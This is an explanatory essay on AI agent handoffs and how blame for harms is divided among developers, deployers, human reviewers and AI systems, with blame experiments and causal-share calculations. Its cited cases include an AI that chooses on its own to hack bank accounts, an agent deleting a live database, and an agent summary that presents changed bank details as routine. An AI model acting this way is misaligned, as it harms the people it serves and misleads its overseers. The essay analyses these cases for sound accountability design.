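# Designing AI agent handoffs so that blame does not default to the last human

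## What a handoff is and why the last person gets blamed

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, such as reading invoices, updating records and sending payments, without a person directing each step. Organisations that use agents often reserve some decisions for people. A handoff is the point at which an agent passes a decision, with information about it, to a person. That person, the reviewer, approves, changes or refuses the agent's proposed action. If the action does harm, the reviewer's approval is often the last human act before the harm and the easiest to find. People can then blame the reviewer even when others did more to shape the result.

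Suppose a company uses an accounts agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details, and the agent enters them in the supplier's record. Two days later, an invoice for £48,000 falls due. The agent asks a clerk to approve the payment and includes a short summary: known supplier, invoice matches purchase order, supplier record updated this week. The clerk approves, and the money goes to the fraudster.

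The fraudster is the most to blame but may be out of reach, so the company looks at how its own side handled the payment. The developer, the organisation that built the agent, let it accept new bank details from an email. A manager at the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to use, decided to send every payment above £10,000 to a person, based on the amount alone. The same manager gave the clerk a quota of 120 approvals a day, which allows about four minutes each. The agent wrote a summary that presented the new account number as a routine update. The clerk approved the payment, and the approval shows only the clerk's name.

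### Three arrangements of oversight

The £10,000 rule makes this handoff an escalation, which is a handoff triggered by a rule, a risk threshold or the agent's own uncertainty. It also places the clerk in one of three common arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual names. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in the process. In the accounts office, this means no large payment leaves without approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes directly, which is how the agent handles invoices below the threshold.

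These names reveal little about how much influence the person has, so Chiodo and colleagues also sort systems by what a person's answer can change. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver can only let the process continue or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes, the driver's choice determines the result. If it takes the driver's input repeatedly along the way, both shape the route. An approval screen with only approve and refuse buttons falls under trivial monitoring, even though the office would describe its clerk as "in the loop".

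Chiodo and colleagues add that responsibility is easier to assign in the simpler arrangements. A single human decision at the end of a process is easy to identify, but in a long exchange between person and machine it is hard to tell which step mattered. The clerk therefore has a very visible part in the payment despite having very little influence over it.

### Cause, moral responsibility, accountability and liability

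"Who is responsible for the £48,000?" can mean "Who helped cause it?" In that sense, all four are responsible, including the agent. But someone can cause harm without deserving blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because a fly has got in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. Moral responsibility means being a proper target for praise or blame. According to the chapter, the agent is not a proper target because blame and punishment cannot affect it.

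Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's part in a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The manager owes the finance director an explanation of the quota whether or not the quota mattered. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or answer for it in court. Blame is looser than any of these. It is anyone's judgement that someone is at fault, whether or not that person deserves it.

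A Scottish case that did not involve AI shows how badly blame can harm an employee who is not legally liable for a loss. In October 2015 a fraudster posing as the managing director of Peebles Media Group, a Glasgow publisher, emailed its credit controller, Patricia Reilly, and told her to make payments. According to the law firm Lindsays, £193,250 went out and the company could recover only £85,265.98. It dismissed Reilly and sued her for the rest. Scottish Financial News' *Peebles Media Group v Patricia Reilly* reported that the judge found her in breach of contract over some of the payments, but the company's claim failed, and it failed again on appeal in 2021. In the BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam*, Reilly said she had been unable to earn a living for four years and had feared losing her house.

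The judgment helps the invented clerk less than it helped Reilly. In *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, Lord Summers (2019) held that Reilly's line manager was responsible for the first payment, of £24,800. The line manager had authority to pay online, made the payment in about two minutes before going on holiday and, the judge accepted, clicked past a fraud warning. Reilly had passed the details to a superior, and responsibility passed with them. The clerk in the accounts office is in the line manager's position, receiving the details and holding the authority to pay. But Summers also warned against hindsight. The company pointed to misspellings and an unusual signature in the emails as obvious signs of fraud, and he thought it was reading them in the light of what it learned later.

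### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually make moral responsibility depend on control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) writes that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have known, so a driver who runs a red light cannot plead that she had never heard of the rule.

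The clerk could have stopped the payment by refusing it, and so had authority, the formal right to make a decision take effect or to stop it. But the clerk did not choose the threshold, the wording of the summary or the number of requests. The clerk also had much less capacity than authority. Capacity is the time, attention, information and skill needed to understand a decision before making it. Suppose the only real check is to phone the supplier, and a call takes twelve minutes, as long as three approvals. A clerk who phoned about every doubtful payment would fall behind the quota by mid-morning.

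Whether the clerk knew enough depends on how the office worked. If the company had trained its clerks to ring the supplier after any change to a record, and had given them time to do it, "supplier record updated this week" was enough warning and the clerk was at fault. But if the same phrase appears on half of all requests, usually because someone has corrected a postcode, it gave no warning. The clerk is then in much the same position as a soldier described in the handbook chapter, who orders a drone to fire at a terror suspect and kills the wrong person because a manufacturing defect led the drone to supply false information. The soldier keeps some responsibility, but less than someone who fires a pistol at a target they have identified themselves.

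The manager is more to blame by this test. The manager knew the quota and the threshold, having set both, and could have changed either on any day before the fraud.

### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for failures over which they had limited control.

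One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to explaining it by their actions alone.

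Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, pulled the plane into a stall. Elish traces part of the blame that followed to the rules for certifying autopilots, which count an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that definition, a bad handoff cannot be the autopilot's fault, which leaves only the pilot to blame. The same will happen to a clerk if an accounts agent's specification treats the job as done once a request reaches the clerk's screen.

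In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and held them solely culpable for the crash. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the accident investigators' report, which concentrated on the pilots, with the wider chain of causes that the appeal court described. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Both companies said they would appeal. A crumple zone need not be permanent, but the pilots' families waited seventeen years, and the earlier acquittal shows how much harder it is to prove causation against an organisation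 distant from the event.

In the third case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, spent more than four seconds misclassifying her, and did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but nobody could have acted on one that late. Criminal and civil liability both fell on the driver.

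Elish also offers a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and both press coverage and lawsuits focused on the manufacturer. She notes that inquiries had already established fault by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, and that technicians could detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain. Crumple zones seem more likely when a harm is sudden and public and the operator appears to have been able to act. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and mainly American press coverage of them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments on blame address that question more directly.

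She leaves legal liability aside, but Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) address it in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink, named after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine, is a person who absorbs legal liability for the consequences of an AI system's advice, in their case a clinician. They explain this by what an injured patient has to prove under the law of England and Wales. To claim against the software company, the patient must find and prove a defect in an opaque product, at great expense, under a 1987 statute that appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital will normally pay, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. The doctor can in principle seek a contribution from the software company, but the company may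 have excluded that right by contract.

The clerk faces less legal risk because the clerk's own employer lost the money, and Summers says employers seldom sue their staff. The clerk is more likely to be dismissed than sued.

### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

Matthias worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. He argued that an operating manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator because it sets out what the machine will do. This does not work for a machine that learns in use. He imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, and nobody, including its manufacturer, could have predicted what it did. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. *A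 Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raised the same concern about AI agents, especially those with no identifiable human owner.

In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because his example is a cancer-detection system for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Many organisations have adopted this solution anyway, but in place of the expert they use a reviewer who has four minutes. This closes the gap on paper but can produce a crumple zone in practice.

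The main reply to Matthias is that ordinary ideas of fault already cover most of these cases. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies two of them to developers. A person is reckless if they know of a risk and take inadequate precautions, and negligent if they don't know of it but perhaps should have. Neither requires control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the danger but drives anyway, then has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but had chosen to take the risk. Similarly, a manager who has read about fraud through changed bank details but still escalates by amount alone is reckless, while one who never looked into it is negligent.

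The chapter concedes that this reply has a limit, since a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises this problem for agents, which may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, many of them unforeseeable to the user. It also predicts that the problem will shrink as the typical failures of agents become common knowledge. A false change of bank details is already foreseeable, so the payment leaves no such gap.

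The chapter also names the user as the most obvious culprit, but its users are a commander who decides to deploy a weapon and the owner of a self-driving car, both of whom chose the risk. In the accounts office, the company made that choice, and the clerk came to work and found the agent already running. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes the related argument that when an agent deletes a company's live database, calling it autonomous draws attention away from the people who defined its permissions and authorised its use.

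The payment does present the problem of many hands, in which several people are at fault and their shares are unclear. The chapter's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

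### What a fair handoff aims at

A fair handoff should make each party answer for what it knew or should have known, and for what it could control, when it acted. The developer's responsibilities include the route by which an email could change a bank account and the form of the summary. The manager's include the threshold and the quota. The clerk answers for the checks the office asked for and left time to make. An organisation can fail at this by holding the clerk responsible for everything, or by dividing the work so finely that nobody has both the authority and the capacity to act.

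Some reviewers deserve the blame. Suppose a clerk reads "bank account changed by email", has a standing instruction to call the supplier and has time to do it, but approves without calling. That clerk is at fault, and a better design would make the fault clearer. Chiodo and colleagues are wary of holding the human liable in any of these arrangements, but they make an exception for conduct that is provably malicious or seriously negligent. They hold that even then the designers remain responsible for building in checks on what the person can do.

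## How observers divide blame between people and AI systems

In experiments on blame, researchers usually write a short story, known as a vignette, about a harm that involved a person and an AI system. Different groups read versions that vary in one detail, such as whether the person could have taken control, and everyone rates how much each party is to blame. Researchers cannot vary one detail at a time in real accidents. Most participants are members of the public who answer online for a small payment.

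Several of these researchers draw on the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory that observers assign blame by asking who caused a harm and whether they meant to. If it was an accident, observers ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on 199 Americans who acted as jurors. When participants thought one party had more of this duty and ability than another, they gave that party at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, versus 58% if the answers had been shuffled at random.

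The clerk who approved the £48,000 payment had an obvious duty to check it. Observers may overestimate the clerk's ability to do so because they can see the refuse button more easily than the quota.

### When the person and the machine both make mistakes

The payment resembles a car crash used in the experiments in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The car had a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who watched and could take over. In some versions the main driver was a machine and the second a human, and in others they swapped places. The main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Both drivers made a mistake, just as the accounts agent proposed a bad payment and the clerk let it through.

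In the first study, 786 US residents rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales, and rated humans about 17 points higher than machines. A second study, with 382 people judging the shared cars, found almost the same gap. Across five studies, being the last driver able to act never raised a rating by more than 2 points, and in one it lowered the rating by nearly 7. If the same holds for handoffs, people blame reviewers more because they are human than because they come last.

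The presence of a human also reduced the blame on the machine. When machines filled both roles, participants gave them an average rating of 68. When a human watched instead, the steering machine's rating fell to 57, although it had driven the same way. Having a human reviewer may therefore give a developer some protection from blame, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

The gap shrank in later studies. It was about 11 points out of 100 when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and less than 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did. The human still received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but so small a gap is weak support for the researchers' prediction that juries will be biased towards clearing manufacturers.

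In another version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver more, by around 60 points in the first two studies, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. A clerk who had plainly done everything right would probably be safe from blame, but the risk is greater for a clerk who missed something that the agent had also missed.

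### The power to intervene

A refuse button lets the clerk stop the agent, much as a manual mode lets a driver take over from an automated car. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame the human more when a manual mode exists, even when the human lacks the time or ability to use it.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) tested whether people blame someone more for harm caused by an AI system when that person could have taken control. In one experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car, safer than any human driver, that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Half of them also read that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. That half condemned the owner more, on seven-point scales for moral responsibility, anger, and how much criticism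 and punishment the owner deserved. Further experiments found the same pattern with a surgical robot that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that missed an early cancer, and a program that lost a widow's fortune by putting it all into one company.

Arnestad and colleagues looked for an explanation in a final experiment, in which 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented it, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. Both judgements were associated with more blame. The effect remained when the researchers told participants that the AI made fewer mistakes than people.

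Even with a manual mode, participants held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the person, though less so than when there was no manual mode. The clerk's refuse button could have a similar effect, since anyone reading about the fraud can imagine the clerk having pressed it. Removing the button is unlikely to be popular. When Arnestad and colleagues asked 97 Americans to choose a car, most wanted a manual mode even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better without them.

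Another option is to have the clerk watch payments (on the loop) rather than approve them (in the loop), but this may not reduce the blame either. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments in which an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency misclassifies a patient, who dies. It reports that 260 people read about a nurse who was in the loop, on the loop or out of it, and held the nurse about equally responsible for approving and for watching.

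Taking the nurse out of the loop altogether made a very large difference (Cohen's d above 1.39, according to the abstract). Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. A deployer that moves its clerks from approving to watching may therefore change their work without changing how the public judges them.

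The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the system was designed. A well-designed system responded to the considerations that the relevant people would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the design failed this standard, participants held the IT staff who built the system and the board that commissioned it more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. The design accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, although the abstract calls the effect on both pronounced.

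If the company investigates the £48,000 payment and finds that the manager chose a poor threshold, observers may well blame the manager. These results give little reason to expect that they will blame the clerk less for it.

### Working with an AI or with a colleague

A clerk might also have approved a payment that another employee had prepared. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations in four studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, where 100 meant the employee was entirely responsible. Some imagined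 they were the employee.

| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Employee's score with an AI | Employee's score with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified client finances | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
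| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper's own summary gives a difference of 14.2 points for the falsified finances, because the paper prints one average as 65.59 in one place and 64.59 in another. With either figure, participants put more responsibility on the employee in every comparison when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves, though people usually try to avoid blame. However, they only imagined the job, and may not have felt what a reviewer feels when a real system has removed some of the choices.

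Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to choose its own actions. People see an AI as working within limits others have set, so they assume the human made the real choices. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's score. But the researchers did not vary autonomy. They asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility, so some people may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

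The studies were also not preregistered. The researchers did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which would have made it harder to choose whichever analysis gave the best result. The first study's effect was small and only just statistically significant, but the three later studies found larger effects in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

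Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. When two colleagues had falsified client finances, most participants left the slider near the middle, splitting the blame roughly evenly. When the team included an AI, answers were about twice as spread out. Some observers would hold the clerk responsible for nearly everything, while others would blame the agent.

Participants could also use the slider only to divide blame between the employee and the AI system, so they couldn't blame a manager who had set an impossible quota or a developer who had built a bad system. A higher score for the employee could mean that participants thought worse of the employee, or only that they saw no point in blaming a machine.

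### Swapping the roles and adding the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports studies in which participants were told exactly who had done what, which participants in the loan stories had to guess. A user asks a powerful AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate 100-point scales, and they blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the harmful method. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In a later version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and the ratings reversed to 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

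Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI for the same conduct. A human who ordered the hack received an average blame rating of 87, while an AI that gave the same order received 57. For carrying out the order, a human received 87 and an AI 47. When the instruction was only to make money, a human who chose to hack received 94 and an AI 74. The comparison is imperfect because it set new participants against those from the earlier study instead of assigning everyone at random.

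The user in these stories starts the process, whereas the clerk reviews it near the end, so the numbers do not apply directly to the clerk. They do suggest that observers look for whoever chose the harmful method. The description "Clerk approves payment to supplier" makes the choice look like the clerk's, while "Agent replaces supplier's bank details based on an email, then asks clerk to approve payment" directs attention to the agent and the people who built it.

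A further study added the developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user asked only for money, the AI thought of the hack, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the user in the first version and the AI in the second. They judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored its test results or never run the tests.

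Adding the developer also lowered the user's ratings, especially for the user who had asked only for money, even though that user now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings barely changed. The last study split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The blame rating of the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated every party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

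This seems to conflict with the hospital experiment, where bad system design did not reduce the blame placed on the nurse. One possible reason is that everyone in the hospital experiment read about the IT staff and the board, whatever the quality of the design, while Carro and Lagnado's earlier participants had not read about a developer. If so, it matters whether the developer and the manager appear in the first account of an incident or only after an investigation has found fault with them.

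### When the AI gets more of the blame

Other experiments have found conditions in which people blame an AI more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied mind perception, or how far people think something can plan, intend and feel. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, including one about a hospital system that put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines. They rated the AI's mind on seven-point scales and divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI, participants assigned it 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company 3 points less. The shares assigned to the programmer and the government did not change significantly.

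That study could not show that perceiving a mind caused the blame, so Joo gave the AI a personality in a second study, with 163 people. One group read about a vaccine system called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking and had a dog, while another read about a nameless program. The description raised perceived mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, but Joo's experiments still supported the link between perceiving a mind in the AI and blaming it. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party independently.

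Joo warns that organisations could use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat. Even an AI without a personality may help them avoid blame. An abstract on Arnestad's employee profile at BI Norwegian Business School describes experiments in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and were less likely to find the company legally liable. Giving the accounts agent a friendly name might therefore help the company more than the clerk. Joo's participants had no reviewer to blame, so the study does not show whether a humanlike agent would reduce the blame placed on a reviewer.

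Mind perception does not always matter either. Participants in the loan experiments thought an AI had much less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain why they held the AI's human partner more responsible. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between perceived mind and the fault people gave an AI, although they asked about the minds of AI systems people used every day, not those in the study's stories.

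In two studies of car accidents, people blamed machines more than humans, even though the researchers did not try to make the machines seem human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six stories about a driver who made a mistake and crashed. Those who read about machine drivers assigned more blame than those who read about humans making the same mistakes. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found the same among 2,647 people when the story left out the details of the accident.

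*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In its three studies, with 628 participants, a human and a machine each acted independently in settings that included driving, medicine and military decisions. In the third study, blaming one more also meant blaming the other less.

### Why the results differ

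Much of the disagreement between studies arises because only some had a person and a machine share a task. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged a human or machine driver that was alone in control, so a machine that crashed had no human partner to take the blame. Awad and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the human. Participants rated a machine at 76 if it drove by itself, but at 60 if a human was supposed to be watching. Meier and colleagues included both a human and a machine, but neither supervised the other. In a handoff, the reviewer supervises the machine, so the experiments on shared control, manual modes and teams are more relevant than those on machines acting alone.

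The rating method also affects the results. Suppose an observer learns about the manager's quota and blames the manager much more. If the observer is dividing 100 points, the extra points must come from the clerk or someone else. With a separate scale for each person, the manager's rating can rise while the clerk's stays the same. This difference would account for Joo's two results about the company, but it cannot account for everything, since Awad and colleagues used separate scales and still found more blame for the human.

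Real decisions differ in the same way. Compensation is a fixed sum, so the more the developer pays, the less others have to pay. A disciplinary panel isn't dividing a fixed amount, so it can dismiss both the clerk and the manager. Evidence against the manager may therefore save the clerk from paying compensation but not from being dismissed.

The amount of detail participants receive is a third source of disagreement. Participants leaned towards blaming the human when Nyilasy and colleagues did not reveal who had made the mistake, and towards blaming the AI when Carro and Lagnado made it clear that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. If a reviewer did the job properly, a vague account of a failed handoff is likely to bring the reviewer more blame than a precise one.

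### Courts, employers and regulators

A participant who rates blame on a slider does not have to examine disputed evidence, follow the law or live with the result. Awad and colleagues argue that people's judgements of imaginary strangers may still resemble their judgements of real ones, though they accept that a real accident would come with upsetting details and other people's opinions. No participant in these experiments judged a reviewer with a quota like the clerk's.

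Courts differ most obviously because they cannot find an AI liable. Nguyen and colleagues studied where the AI's share of the blame goes in that case. Of 190 participants, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, for a total of 55%. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their original shares, which gave the deployer 47%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the deployer to 30%.

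In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Scaling up the remaining shares would explain much of this, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim or user received more than scaling would give them. The clerk's employer would normally pay any such share. These participants decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors, as did those in similar studies of doctors who use AI. Not every claim reaches a jury, and a judge decided the one against Patricia Reilly.

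The Uber crash in Arizona fits the pattern in the experiments. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts, and Awad and colleagues note that a county prosecutor had cleared the company of criminal liability. But prosecutors have to consider what they can prove, so these decisions do not show that they shared the public's bias.

Employers differ even more from the participants in these studies. The manager who reviews the clerk's mistake may have set the quota, and has an obvious interest in who is blamed. But the manager may also know that the clerk is careful and overworked, which favors the opposite judgment. None of the experiments put participants in that position. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said about responsibility, not whether anyone would punish a colleague or report an error.

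Public opinion can affect what regulators choose to investigate, even though regulators can spend months on an investigation and demand documents that the public never sees. Awad and colleagues point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars, because drivers were blamed for crashes. New laws later required manufacturers to make cars that protected their occupants. The researchers fear that the public will likewise blame inattentive drivers for crashes in automated cars and put too little pressure on the companies to improve their designs.

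## Working out who shaped the outcome

The experiments on blame recorded people's impressions. An investigator could instead work out what would have happened if each party had acted differently, and use the answers to calculate each party's causal share, a number for how much its conduct contributed to the outcome. There are several ways to calculate this share, and they give different results for the clerk.

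To compare them, reduce the £48,000 payment to three faults and leave the fraudster aside for now:

- A: the agent's summary left out the new bank details.
- M: the manager's quota left no time to phone the supplier.
- C: the clerk would not have phoned anyway.

Assume that the clerk would have refused the payment if the summary had shown the new details, and that otherwise only a phone call would have exposed the fraud. The company then loses the money if A holds and either M or C holds. Suppose at first that all three hold.

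### The but-for test

The simplest method is to ask whether the harm would have happened but for one party's conduct. As Carro and Lagnado point out, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant was a but-for cause of the injury. The unclear summary meets this test, because the clerk would have refused the payment if the summary had been clear. The manager's quota fails it, because a clerk with more time still would not have phoned, and the clerk's unwillingness to phone fails it because there was no time. The manager and the clerk can each point to the other, and the test clears them both, although they could have saved the money if both had acted differently.

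The but-for test fails whenever any one of several causes would have been enough. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by this test nobody caused it.

One repair is the NESS test from legal theory, which Mu and Najib (2026) build on in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. A bad summary and a tight quota are together enough to lose the money, but neither is enough alone, so both are causes. The clerk's unwillingness is a cause for the same reason. All three faults now count, but the test does not rank them.

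Ordinary judgements of cause do not follow the but-for test closely either. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story ordered the hack, participants' ratings of how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. They still rated the user as more of a cause, at 82 out of 100 against 62 for the AI.

### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no question of whether a party caused an outcome with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the party's conduct to decide the outcome. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

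Changing the summary alone would have changed the outcome of the payment, so the summary's degree of responsibility is 1. Changing the quota would have changed the outcome only if the clerk's willingness to phone had also been different, so the quota's degree is 1/2. The clerk's degree is also 1/2.

These degrees add up to 2 because they measure how close each party came to being decisive, not shares of a fixed total. That makes them better suited to a disciplinary panel than to a court that has to split compensation. They also match ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 survey, reports an experiment in which this model predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual model did.

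### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value divides a fixed total. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to share the gains when people cooperate, and it works for harms too. To calculate it, you start with no faults, add them one at a time, and assign the whole harm to the fault that changes the outcome from safe to harmful. You repeat this for every possible order, and each fault's share is the average of what it was assigned.

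Three faults can occur in six orders. The summary changes the outcome when it comes second or last, which happens in four of the six. When the summary comes first, the outcome changes with the second fault, which is the quota in one order and the clerk in the other. The summary's share is therefore 2/3, and the quota and the clerk have 1/6 each.

In general, the share of party i among n parties is

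share(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v(S) is the harm that the faults in S would cause by themselves. In the payment, v is 1 if those faults would lose the money and 0 if they would not.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend this way of sharing blame with three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame that the whole group deserves. Renaming the parties must not change anyone's share. If a party contributes at least as much to every possible group in one case as in another, its share in the first case must be at least as large as in the second. A theorem from 1985 shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, so anyone who rejects the shares it assigns has to reject one of them.

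Some philosophers would deny that a group's responsibility can be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 1968 argument by Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from the way the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots. In support of dividing responsibility, they cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage one party does depends on what earlier parties did. The results fitted some past judgments.

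The shares change sharply with the facts. This table gives the Shapley share for each fault, followed by the Chockler–Halpern degree in brackets.

| What the evidence shows | Summary (A) | Quota (M) | Clerk (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to phone, and the clerk would not have phoned anyway | 2/3 (1) | 1/6 (1/2) | 1/6 (1/2) |
| No time to phone, but the clerk would have phoned given time | 1/2 (1) | 1/2 (1) | 0 (0) |
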